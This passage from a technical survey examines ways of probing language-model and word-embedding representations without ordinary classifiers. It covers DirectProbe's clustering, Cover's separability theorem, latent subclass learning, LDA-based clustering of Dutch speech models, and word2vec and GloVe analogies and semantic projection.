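$$w^\top x + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in one group}, \qquad w^\top x + b \le -1 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the other}.$$

A linear-programming solver determines whether a solution exists. The example has none. The verb at 4 lies between the nouns at 2 and 7, so its value of $wx + b$ is a weighted average of theirs. Both nouns' values must be at least 1, so the verb's value can't be −1 or less.

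To save time, the published program first merges all words with the same label, then checks for overlaps. If it finds none, it stops. The groups are then the gold categories, and the clustering shows only that these categories are separable. Otherwise, the program goes back to the first merge that caused an overlap and continues from there, checking for overlaps as it merges.

The distance between two groups is the width of the gap between their hulls. DirectProbe computes it by training a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups, and doubling the margin. Both the overlap test and the distances therefore involve fitting linear separators to labelled data, even though the paper's subtitle describes studying representations "without classifiers". The method's real advantage is that there is no architecture to choose and no random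 starting point.

### Groups, distances and errors

Zhou and Srikumar tested five models on five tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they used 16,860 English words with 17 tags. DirectProbe returned exactly 17 groups for ELMo, RoBERTa-base and both sizes of BERT, so in these four models a hyperplane can separate the training words of any two tags. This does not guarantee that a single linear classifier can assign all 17 tags correctly, because the pairwise boundaries may not be consistent with one another. Of the 25 combinations of model and task, only RoBERTa-large on part-of-speech tagging did not give exactly one group per label.

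A measure that gives the same result 24 times out of 25 can't be used to rank models, but the distances between labels vary more. The table shows the smallest distance between two labels in BERT-base's last layer, before and after fine-tuning on each task, and the best classifier's accuracy.

| Task | Smallest distance before | After | Best accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
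| Semantic role of a preposition | 0.78 | 4.23 | 77.5 | 81.6 |
| Semantic function of a preposition | 0.33 | 2.69 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| Part of speech | 0.30 | 0.77 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Semantic relation between two nominals | 0.42 | 4.73 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| Dependency relation between two words | 0.35 | 1.08 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

Fine-tuning increased both distance and accuracy on every task, but the growth in distance poorly predicts the gain in accuracy. For semantic relations, the distance grew elevenfold and accuracy rose by 3.2 points, while for dependency relations, the distance tripled and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Distances also cannot be compared between tasks. Before fine-tuning, preposition roles had the largest distance but the lowest accuracy.

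Distances would also grow if fine-tuning stretched the whole space. In their follow-up, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that the groups move in different directions and by different amounts, so stretching isn't the whole explanation. They also fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and measured the effect on another. Training on preposition roles widened the gaps around 27 of the 40 preposition functions, and accuracy on functions rose from 87.8 to 88.5 percent. Training on parts of speech, where every preposition gets the same tag, narrowed the gaps around all 40, and accuracy fell to 83.2 percent. This is better evidence that the gaps matter, because they shrank in the one case where, in theory, they should, and accuracy fell with them.

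Distances between labels also help predict which ones a classifier will confuse. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of distances into three equal parts and counted the best classifier's errors in each. Nearly all the errors involved pairs of labels in the closest third of the range, but on some tasks most of the pairs were in that third.

| Task | Label pairs in the closest third of the range (%) | Errors on those pairs (%) |
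| --- | --- | --- |
| Preposition role | 54 | 97.2 |
| Preposition function | 42 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 75 | 99.2 |
| Semantic relation | 44 | 93.2 |
| Dependency relation | 86 | 99.97 |

The figure for dependency relations is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and the preposition tasks give the clearest support. Label frequency may explain part of the pattern. A label with many examples tends to have a larger hull, which brings it closer to its neighbours, and it also has more test examples that can be misclassified.

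DirectProbe can also label new words by assigning each one to the nearest group. On parts of speech in BERT-base, this gave 93.6 percent accuracy, close to the 94.1 percent of the best of 21 classifiers. On semantic relations, its accuracy was 80.3 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the best classifier. The two scores rose and fell together across the five models, so this method is useful for ranking representations even where it underestimates the accuracy a trained classifier can reach.

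### The 1,487 groups of RoBERTa-large

For RoBERTa-large, DirectProbe divided the 17 parts of speech into 1,487 groups. Yet a linear classifier correctly labeled all but about five of the 16,860 training words (99.97 percent).

Five difficult words require far fewer than 1,487 groups if the tags are separable without them. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a hyperplane can pass through all five words. Splitting each tag's remaining words along that hyperplane gives at most 34 groups, and none of their hulls can contain the five words, which lie exactly on the hyperplane. Making each of the five its own group brings the total to at most 39.

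DirectProbe probably missed such a solution because it never undoes a merge. An early merge between close neighbours can produce a group whose shape rules out better merges later. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest number of groups, but they still take the count as a sign that RoBERTa-large needs a non-linear classifier. The accuracies don't support this interpretation. The best tagger was a neural network for all five models, including the four with 17 groups. The best tagger for RoBERTa-large also reached 94.3 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for BERT-large, whose vectors are perfectly separable.

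In a more extreme case from the follow-up, Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning BERT-tiny, a model with 128-dimensional vectors, reduced the number of part-of-speech groups from 3,936 to 20, while the best accuracy rose only from 90.8 to 91.7 percent. A few awkwardly placed words, which may be annotation errors or odd usages, greatly change the number of groups but barely affect accuracy.

The definition of the version space lets one discard groups of one or two words as noise by setting $\epsilon$ above zero, although the published experiments kept them all. Reporting the share of each tag's words that lies in its largest group would also help, because it would distinguish a tag with 99 percent of its words in one group and the rest scattered from one that really occupies hundreds of regions.

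### When separability is uninformative

Getting exactly one group per label may also mean very little, because a few points in a space with many dimensions are separable however they are labelled. A theorem usually credited to Thomas Cover gives the exact numbers. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and label each one yes or no. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ of them are linearly independent, the number of labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

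$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $p$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ such labelings, and

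$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1).$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula. A hyperplane that need not pass through the origin, like the one in DirectProbe's test, has one extra adjustable number, so $N$ is the dimension of the vectors plus one. For four points on a plane, $N$ is 3 and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that a line cannot separate are those in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

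*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the share of separable labelings as 1 when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly one half when there are twice as many. The share drops abruptly when the space has many dimensions. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so $N$ is 769 and the halfway point is 1,538 words. By Orhan's approximation, about 99.99 percent of random labelings are separable with 1,400 words and fewer than 0.01 percent with 1,700.

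DirectProbe's tagging data has 16,860 words, but the method separates two labels at a time, so the relevant number is how many examples those two labels have together. The last two tasks in the table classify pairs of words, so each of their vectors joins two BERT vectors and is twice as long.

| Task | Labels | Training examples | Average examples per pair of labels | Halfway point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
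| Preposition role | 46 | 4,282 | 186 | 1,538 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 4,282 | 214 | 1,538 |
| Part of speech | 17 | 16,860 | 1,984 | 1,538 |
| Semantic relation | 10 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 3,074 |
| Dependency relation | 47 | 42,081 | 1,791 | 3,074 |

The average pair of labels lies beyond the halfway point only for parts of speech. In the other tasks, an average pair would almost certainly be separable even if the two labels had been assigned by coin flip, so separability is meaningful only for the most frequent labels. Even for parts of speech, separability is not informative about rare tags.

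The formula is only a guide for real vectors. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labelings are separable when points are not in general position, so separability can be more informative for structured data than the table suggests. Repeated words make separability less informative. If all occurrences of "dog" have nearly the same vector and the same tag, they are little harder to separate than a single point, so the effective number of points is closer to the number of distinct words.

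Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also calls a new point ambiguous if some of the hyperplanes that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. With random labels in a high-dimensional space, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training points per dimension. A large version space can therefore mean that the labels lie far apart, or only that there were too few words to rule out many hyperplanes. Accuracy on new words distinguishes the two cases, which makes DirectProbe's nearest-group score more trustworthy than its count of groups.

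### Latent subclass learning

Latent subclass learning does train a classifier, but on labels that don't contain the categories of interest. Michael and colleagues used it on several tasks, one of which was to decide whether a noun phrase is a named entity, a class that in their data includes people, places, dates and amounts. The classifier sees only "yes" or "no". Ordinary logistic regression would give it one row of weights, but here it has $N$ rows, one for each potential subclass:

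$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right) = \frac{\sum_i e^{W_i x}}{1 + \sum_i e^{W_i x}}.$$

A high score from any one subclass is enough for a "yes". With two subclasses, a phrase that scores 3 on the first and 0 on the second has a probability of 21.1/22.1, or 0.95. A phrase with the scores reversed has the same probability but belongs to the second subclass. The training labels don't distinguish between these two cases, so any consistent split between the subclasses has to come from the vectors.

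The classifier could also use one subclass for everything. Two extra terms in the training loss discourage this. Let $C(x)$ be the probabilities of the subclasses for a phrase $x$, and let $H$ be entropy. The terms are

$$L_{be} = \log N - H\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, C(x)\big), \qquad L_{ie} = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(C(x)\big).$$

The first term is small when the classifier uses the subclasses equally often across a batch of phrases, and the second is small when each phrase clearly belongs to one subclass. With equal weights, minimising their sum maximises the mutual information between phrases and subclasses. An experiment on BERT-large shows why both terms are necessary. "Effective subclasses" is the number of equally large subclasses that would have the same entropy, and "subclasses per phrase" is the average number over which the classifier spreads its probability for a phrase. B-cubed F1, as before,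 measures agreement with the annotators' categories.

| Extra terms | Effective subclasses | Subclasses per phrase | B-cubed F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| First only | 4.8 | 31.2 | 0.27 |
| Second only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Both | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.48 |

With only the first term, the classifier meets the equal-use requirement by spreading each phrase over nearly all 32 available subclasses, while with only the second it puts every phrase in the same subclass. For comparison, a classifier trained directly on the entity types scored 0.87. Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the two terms by how well the resulting subclasses agreed with the annotators' categories, so those categories had some indirect influence on the result.

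### What emerged from yes and no

The main experiments compared ELMo with BERT-large. These are the B-cubed F1 scores for seven types of entity.

| Entity type | ELMo | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Percentage | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Law | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's subclasses include a clear category of people, although nothing in training distinguished people from dates or companies. BERT tends to group people with countries and nationalities, but it separates dates well. Michael and colleagues suggest that names may be harder to recognise as a group because BERT splits rare words into pieces. They attribute the near-zero scores of the lowest-scoring types to a lack of specialised world knowledge. However, those types are also rare, and a rare type that shares a subclass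 with a common one will score close to zero even if the model encodes that knowledge.

The annotators separated cardinals such as "three" from ordinals such as "third", but both models grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers separate.

For semantic roles, the task was to decide whether a phrase is an argument of a given verb. The annotations come from PropBank, which numbers each verb's main arguments, so that ARG0 is typically whoever acts and ARG1 whatever the action affects. BERT produced 18.7 effective subclasses and ELMo 22.4, compared with only 8.7 for the annotated roles. BERT's subclasses had a precision of 0.52 for ARG0 but a recall of only 0.17, so they split that role into many fairly pure parts. Such a split is linguistically plausible because the numbered roles differ in meaning from verb to verb.

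But the extra term for equal use of the subclasses also rewards splitting categories. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, has only one positive category, yet the method produced 14 to 16 effective subclasses. These may be meaningful distinctions that the annotation lacks, but their number doesn't establish this. Someone would have to examine the members of each subclass, as with any other cluster.

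### The static baseline

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiments with BERT's static embeddings.

| Task | F1, static BERT | F1, BERT-large | Effective subclasses, static BERT | Effective subclasses, BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Dependencies | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 18.7 |

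The F1 scores for phrase types and semantic roles make the static embeddings look as good as the full model. This is an artefact of B-cubed, which gives a respectable score to a clustering that puts nearly everything together. A better comparison uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how often two gold labels share a subclass relative to chance:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(a, b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}.$$

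The measure is 1 if two labels always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. For the static embeddings, values were close to 0 on nearly all label pairs, and the study concludes that these embeddings encode virtually no information about the gold categories.

That conclusion goes too far, because subclasses can form only if the classifier learns the yes-or-no task, and with static embeddings it mostly didn't. Its accuracy was 50 percent on phrases and dependencies and 46 percent on semantic roles, about the same as guessing. The failure shows that these tasks need context. For example, whether "the old man" is a complete phrase depends on the sentence around it. Static embeddings could fail at these tasks and still separate, say, names from dates.

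### High specificity and low power

Michael and colleagues describe their method as having high specificity but low power, meaning that it rarely finds structure that isn't there but often misses structure that is. The same is true of free clustering. ELMo's category of people is therefore strong evidence that the category is prominent in its vectors, but its score of 0.38 for dates is no evidence that ELMo represents dates poorly.

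The subclasses may reflect other distinctions, and a different yes-or-no task might have produced a subclass for dates. The choice of task matters because a subclass has to help distinguish positive examples from negative ones. Dates may differ from ordinary noun phrases in a way that laws don't, even if the vectors clearly distinguish laws from dates.

### Clusters after a label-trained projection

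Labels have more influence in the third approach than the word "clustering" suggests. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) examines when and in which layers six models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, without transcripts, come to represent speech sounds, syllables, words and parts of speech.

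For each kind of category they first applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find the directions $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w},$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the category averages are and $S_W$ how much the members of a category vary among themselves. With $K$ categories there are at most $K - 1$ such directions. They then computed the silhouette score in this smaller space, using the gold categories as the clusters. No algorithm looks for groups at any point. The score measures how tightly the known categories hold together after a projection trained to pull them apart, which makes the method a supervised probe with an unusual scoring rule.

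The part-of-speech test illustrates the risk. It used 600 spoken words in four categories, training on 480 of them in each round. The vectors had 768 dimensions, and with fewer training words than dimensions, almost any labels would be separable, as Cover's theorem predicts. The test guards against this by scoring only the other 120 words, none of which share a word form with the training data, so memorising individual words doesn't help.

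A second safeguard is to compare the speech models with a model trained on non-speech sounds, applying the same projection to its vectors. The labels were also the same, so they alone can't explain a difference between the models. The speech models' scores for most kinds of linguistic structure exceeded this baseline after about 10,000 training steps, but their scores for parts of speech did so only after about 25,000. Such comparisons between models and training stages are the study's most reliable results. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the study reports none without the projection.

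An earlier study by the same group, *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what the labels contribute. It reduced the vectors to the same number of dimensions with LDA and with principal component analysis, which uses no labels. For speech sounds, silhouette scores were significantly higher with LDA, and the advantage of a model trained on Dutch over models trained on English or many languages was clear only with LDA. For words, the two methods gave similar scores. Apparently, word identity is prominent enough to be found without labels, while the distinctions between Dutch speech sounds occupy a small part of the space that the labels help to find.

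Neither study measured how much the labels add for parts of speech. In text models, the general difference between nouns and verbs accounts for very little of the variation among words that can be either. So parts of speech in spoken Dutch may well resemble speech sounds more than words, with much of their apparent clustering due to the projection. Recomputing the silhouette scores with principal components would show whether this is so, and would take little work.

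## Analysing static word embeddings by neighbours, analogies and directions

Researchers can analyse static embeddings without training a classifier. They list a word's nearest neighbours, solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, and find directions. They often get a direction from just two words, for example by subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", whereas linear discriminant analysis needs many labelled examples. Researchers have mostly used these three methods on stand-alone embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, rather than on the token embedding table inside a language model.

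### How word2vec learns

Word2vec is a program that a team at Google released in 2013. Its skip-gram version goes through a corpus and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts the words within a few positions of it. Every word has two vectors, $v$ for its role as the predicting word and $v'$ for its role as context. Researchers normally keep only $v$ as the embedding. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability that word $j$ occurs near word $i$ as

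$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(v'_j \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{w} \exp(v'_w \cdot v_i)}.$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which had 692,000 words in their experiments, so computing it at every step would take too long. Negative sampling replaces it with an easier task, telling a real neighbour $j$ from $k$ randomly drawn words $n_1, \dots, n_k$. Training maximises

$$\log \sigma(v'_j \cdot v_i) + \sum_{m=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_m} \cdot v_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

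The first term raises the dot product for words that occur together, and the second lowers it for random pairs. "Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup" and "drink", so training moves their vectors towards the same context vectors, and therefore close to each other. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the semantic information in the embedding to this convergence.

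### Pointwise mutual information and GloVe

The dot products that word2vec learns are closely related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$. If "ice" and "solid" each make up one word in 10,000, we would expect one pair in 100 million to consist of them by chance. If the pair is eight times as common, its PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. Unrelated words have a PMI near 0, and words that appear together less often than chance have a negative PMI.

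In negative sampling, real pairs turn up in proportion to $P(i,j)$ and random ones in proportion to $k\,P(i)\,P(j)$, provided that the program draws random words according to their frequency. The best prediction is then the logarithm of the ratio, so with enough dimensions to fit every pair separately,

$$v'_j \cdot v_i = \mathrm{PMI}(i,j) - \log k.$$

Real embeddings only approximate this, because they have a few hundred dimensions and word2vec draws its random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which worked better in practice. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), such models learn the leading eigenvectors, or broadest patterns, of a matrix close to the PMI matrix.

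GloVe uses the same information but counts first. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, tabulate how often word $j$ occurs near word $i$ in the whole corpus, written $X_{ij}$, and look for vectors such that

$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}.$$

The two $b$ terms can absorb how common each word is, which leaves the vectors to fit something like PMI. Training minimises the weighted squared error, where the weight is $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for pairs seen fewer than 100 times and 1 for the rest. A pair seen once therefore has a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that never occurs has a weight of 0.

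Pennington and colleagues arrived at this formula by comparing the contexts of related words, such as "ice" and "steam".

| Context word $k$ | $P(k \mid \text{ice}) / P(k \mid \text{steam})$ | Logarithm of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| solid | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| gas | 0.085 | −2.5 |
| water | 1.36 | 0.3 |
| fashion | 0.96 | 0.0 |

"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both, so their ratios are close to 1 and they don't help to tell the two words apart. The ratios for "solid" and "gas" are far from 1. Apart from the $b$ terms, the log ratio equals $(w_{\text{ice}} - w_{\text{steam}}) \cdot \tilde{w}_k$. The difference between two word vectors therefore reflects which context words are more common near one word than near the other, which is a reason to expect vector subtraction to be meaningful.

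### Nearest neighbours

To list a word's neighbours, one computes the cosine similarity between its vector and every other vector in the vocabulary and sorts the results. The list is easy to read but doesn't show how the words are related. In one of Mikolov and colleagues' embeddings, the closest entry to "chess master" was "chess grandmaster", a closely related title, and in another it was "Garry Kasparov", a grandmaster.

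The kind of neighbours a word has depends partly on the size of the context window. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared skip-gram embeddings that differed only in their windows. With two words on each side, the embedding solved 70 percent of analogies between a verb's base form and its third-person form ("decrease" and "decreases"), compared with 44 percent for a window of ten. The larger window did better on analogies between US cities and their states, solving 68 percent compared with 42 percent for the smaller one. Words immediately next to a verb indicate its grammatical form, while a wider window captures more of the topic. A small window is therefore better for finding grammatical structure, and a neighbour list full of topical associations may only mean that the window was wide.

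### Analogies by vector arithmetic

An analogy has the form "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?". The offset method computes $a^* - a + b$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

$$x^* = \underset{x \notin \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \cos(x,\ a^* - a + b).$$

Mikolov and colleagues report that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding that for "France" gives a vector closest to "Paris". The search excludes the three query words. The standard test set has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, some about grammar ("quick" and "quickly") and others about the world. Pennington and colleagues' best GloVe embedding, trained on 42 billion tokens, answered 75 percent of them correctly. Such totals give some categories much more weight than others, since about a quarter of the questions are about national capitals and fewer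 than 3 percent are about gender.

Adding two word vectors also gives sensible results. The sum of "Czech" and "currency" is closest to "koruna", while the sum of "Russian" and "river" is closest to "Moscow", followed by "Volga River". Mikolov and colleagues explain that adding vectors roughly multiplies the two words' context probabilities, so the sum tends to be close to words that fit both.

### Why king − man + woman can equal queen

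Suppose that each word has two attributes, royal and male, with the value +1 if it has the property and −1 if it doesn't.

| Word | Royal | Male | Royal × male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| man | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| queen | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For king − man + woman, the royal attribute is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the male attribute is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which are the values for "queen".

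This is only arithmetic on attributes, and a word embedding contains no such list. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, supply the missing step by assuming that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. In the simplest version of their theory, sharing a value of attribute $k$ multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by $1 + s_k$, and having opposite values multiplies it by $1 - s_k$. If $\alpha_i^k$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, then

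$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \prod_k \left(1 + s_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k\right).$$

Taking logarithms gives the PMI and turns the product into a sum. Since $\alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k$ can only be 1 or −1, each term is exactly a constant plus a multiple of it:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \alpha_i^k \alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{1 + s_k}{1 - s_k}.$$

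Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha^k$. An embedding that reproduces the PMI therefore contains the attribute list, with each attribute scaled according to its strength. With $s = 0.8$ for royal and $s = 0.6$ for male, "king" is at (1.05, 0.83), "man" at (−1.05, 0.83) and "woman" at (−1.05, −0.83). King − man + woman gives (1.05, −0.83), exactly the position of "queen". The constant adds the same coordinate to every word, and since 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, it does not affect the result.

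The logarithm is essential because without it, multiplying out the original product for two attributes leaves an extra term, $s_1 s_2$ times the product of all four attribute values. An embedding of the raw ratios therefore has a third coordinate proportional to royal × male. In that coordinate, king − man + woman gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but "queen" has −1. In simulations by Korchinski and colleagues, embeddings of the PMI solved every analogy once they had as many dimensions as there were attributes, while embeddings of the raw ratios got worse as additional dimensions included these products. The logarithm also improved accuracy on counts from Wikipedia.

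Their theory also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work when researchers remove the co-occurrences of pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen". The maleness of "king" affects how often it occurs near thousands of other words, and deleting its co-occurrences with "queen" changes only one of these counts. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of all such pairs for a relation from the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely fell.

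Earlier theories had to assume that the contexts distinguishing "king" from "queen" are the same as those distinguishing "man" from "woman". In this theory, that follows from the attributes being independent. Real attributes are surely not independent, and most combinations of them have no word. The simulated analogies still worked well with random noise in the counts and with 85 percent of the possible words missing, so the theory doesn't need its assumptions to hold exactly.

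### How much of the score comes from the offset?

The offset method can give a correct answer that doesn't come from the vector arithmetic. When Linzen ran it without excluding the query words, the closest word to $a^* - a + b$ was $b$ in 93 percent of cases and $a^*$ in another 5 percent. For example, to complete "debug" is to "debugging" as "scream" is to "screaming", the method would typically return "scream".

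Excluding the query words creates a second problem. If the offset is small, the calculation gives a vector near $b$, and the closest remaining word is often $b$'s nearest neighbour. For many questions that neighbour is the right answer, since "screaming" is close to "scream" regardless of the offset between "debug" and "debugging". Linzen therefore tested baselines that ignore part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of $b$, and another the word closest to $a^*$ and $b$ together, without using $a$. The baseline scores here are calculated from the margins he reports.

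| Window (words on each side) | Offset method | Nearest to $b$ | Nearest to $a^*$ and $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With a window of five or ten, ignoring $a$ still gives more than half of the full score. Plurals are an extreme case, because with a window of five the nearest neighbour of the singular was the correct plural 70 percent of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave the correct plural 45 percent of the time. The embedding with the smallest window has the lowest total score but the most evidence of consistent offsets, so ranking embeddings by total score can be misleading.

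Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from $a$ to $a^*$ matched the one from $b$ to $b^*$, accuracy should be the same in both directions, but it fell by 0.11 on average. The largest drop, from 0.69 to 0.17, was for US cities and states. This is partly to be expected, because a state has many cities, so the reversed question has several possible answers. Accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for the most common capitals, where that ambiguity doesn't arise.

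The first part of the objection has reasonable replies. Linzen himself grants that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the query words. More importantly, the two offsets can be similar even when the method returns $b$. Suppose they have the same length $L$ and differ by an angle $\theta$. The calculation ends at a distance $L$ from $b$ and $2L \sin(\theta/2)$ from the correct answer, so $b$ is closer whenever the angle exceeds 60 degrees (a cosine below 0.5). Two random directions in 300 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.15. Offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be much more similar than chance, yet the literal method would still return $b$. Excluding the query words lets the test detect this partial agreement.

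The theory of Korchinski and colleagues makes the stronger prediction that the arithmetic yields the answer itself. Their accuracy formula, as printed, searches the whole vocabulary without excluding any words. If their program does the same, the first half of Linzen's objection does not apply to their Wikipedia scores.

The objection based on the baselines is harder to answer. Analogy scores well above the baselines show that offsets contribute something, but a raw accuracy of 60 or 75 percent doesn't show how much. Linzen recommends reporting the baselines with every analogy score. Measuring the cosine between offsets would be better still, because it doesn't depend on which other words are nearby.

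Analogy scores also vary by relation, from 0.13 to 0.90 in Linzen's five-word embedding. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared offsets with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. Offsets matched the judgements better for some relations than for others. Chen and colleagues argue that part of the mismatch comes from constraints that any vector space imposes, which more training data would not remove.

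### Months, years and places

Attributes with two values produce parallelograms, but a month or a year is a position on a continuous scale. Karkada and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Korchinski's, extend the theory to such cases. They start from a symmetry in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

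The simplest pattern with this symmetry is a cosine wave over the year. If $t_i$ is the number of month $i$, a standard identity gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = A \cos\frac{2\pi (t_i - t_j)}{12} = A\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t_i}{12} \cos\frac{2\pi t_j}{12} + \sin\frac{2\pi t_i}{12} \sin\frac{2\pi t_j}{12}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of two points on a circle of radius $\sqrt{A}$. The months therefore form a ring, with January opposite July and at right angles to April. In real text, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, which adds faster, weaker waves that make the ring ripple in further dimensions. Years form an open curve because they don't wrap around. US states form something like a map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model.

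The months still formed a ring after every co-occurrence of two months was deleted from the counts. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months back in order. Number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not enough.

Clustering word vectors that form these shapes can be misleading. K-means with K = 4 would cut the ring of months into four arcs, which might look like seasons although the ring has no gaps. Projecting the ring onto the line from January to July also loses information, because April and October fall at the same point. Years are easier to represent along a single direction, because the slowest wave along an open curve rises steadily from one end to the other. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover such a coordinate from relatively few principal components.

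### Projecting words onto a scale

Overall similarity mixes many properties. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are, and one cosine can't express both facts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, separate such properties by projecting words onto lines between opposites. For size they took the GloVe vectors of "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. Averaging the nine possible differences is the same as subtracting one group's average from the other's:

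$$d_{\text{size}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(w_{\text{large}} + w_{\text{big}} + w_{\text{huge}}) - \tfrac{1}{3}(w_{\text{small}} + w_{\text{little}} + w_{\text{tiny}}).$$

An animal's score is the dot product of its vector with $d_{\text{size}}$. Human ratings were used only to check the results. For each of 52 category-feature pairs, 25 people rated the items, typically 50, on a sliding scale.

The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47. For a random pair of items, GloVe's order typically matched people's 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results varied widely across the 52 combinations, and 32 were statistically significant.

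| Category | Feature | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First names | Gender | 0.94 |
| Animals | Wetness | 0.79 |
| Animals | Size | 0.67 |
| Animals | Danger | 0.60 |
| Animals | Intelligence | 0.08 |
| Animals | Weight | 0.07 |
| Cities | Cost | −0.16 |

Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the failures. When Grand and colleagues split the raters in half, the two halves' ratings typically correlated at 0.94. Even after adjusting for the remaining disagreement, the projections accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation they could have explained.

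Large animals are usually heavy, so an embedding that orders animals correctly by size must contain most of the information needed to order them by weight. A low score on weight is more likely to come from the words that define the scale, which presumably include "heavy" and "light". Both have common meanings unrelated to weight, as in "heavy rain" and "light blue". A low score therefore doesn't establish that the information is missing, because the researcher may have chosen a poor line.

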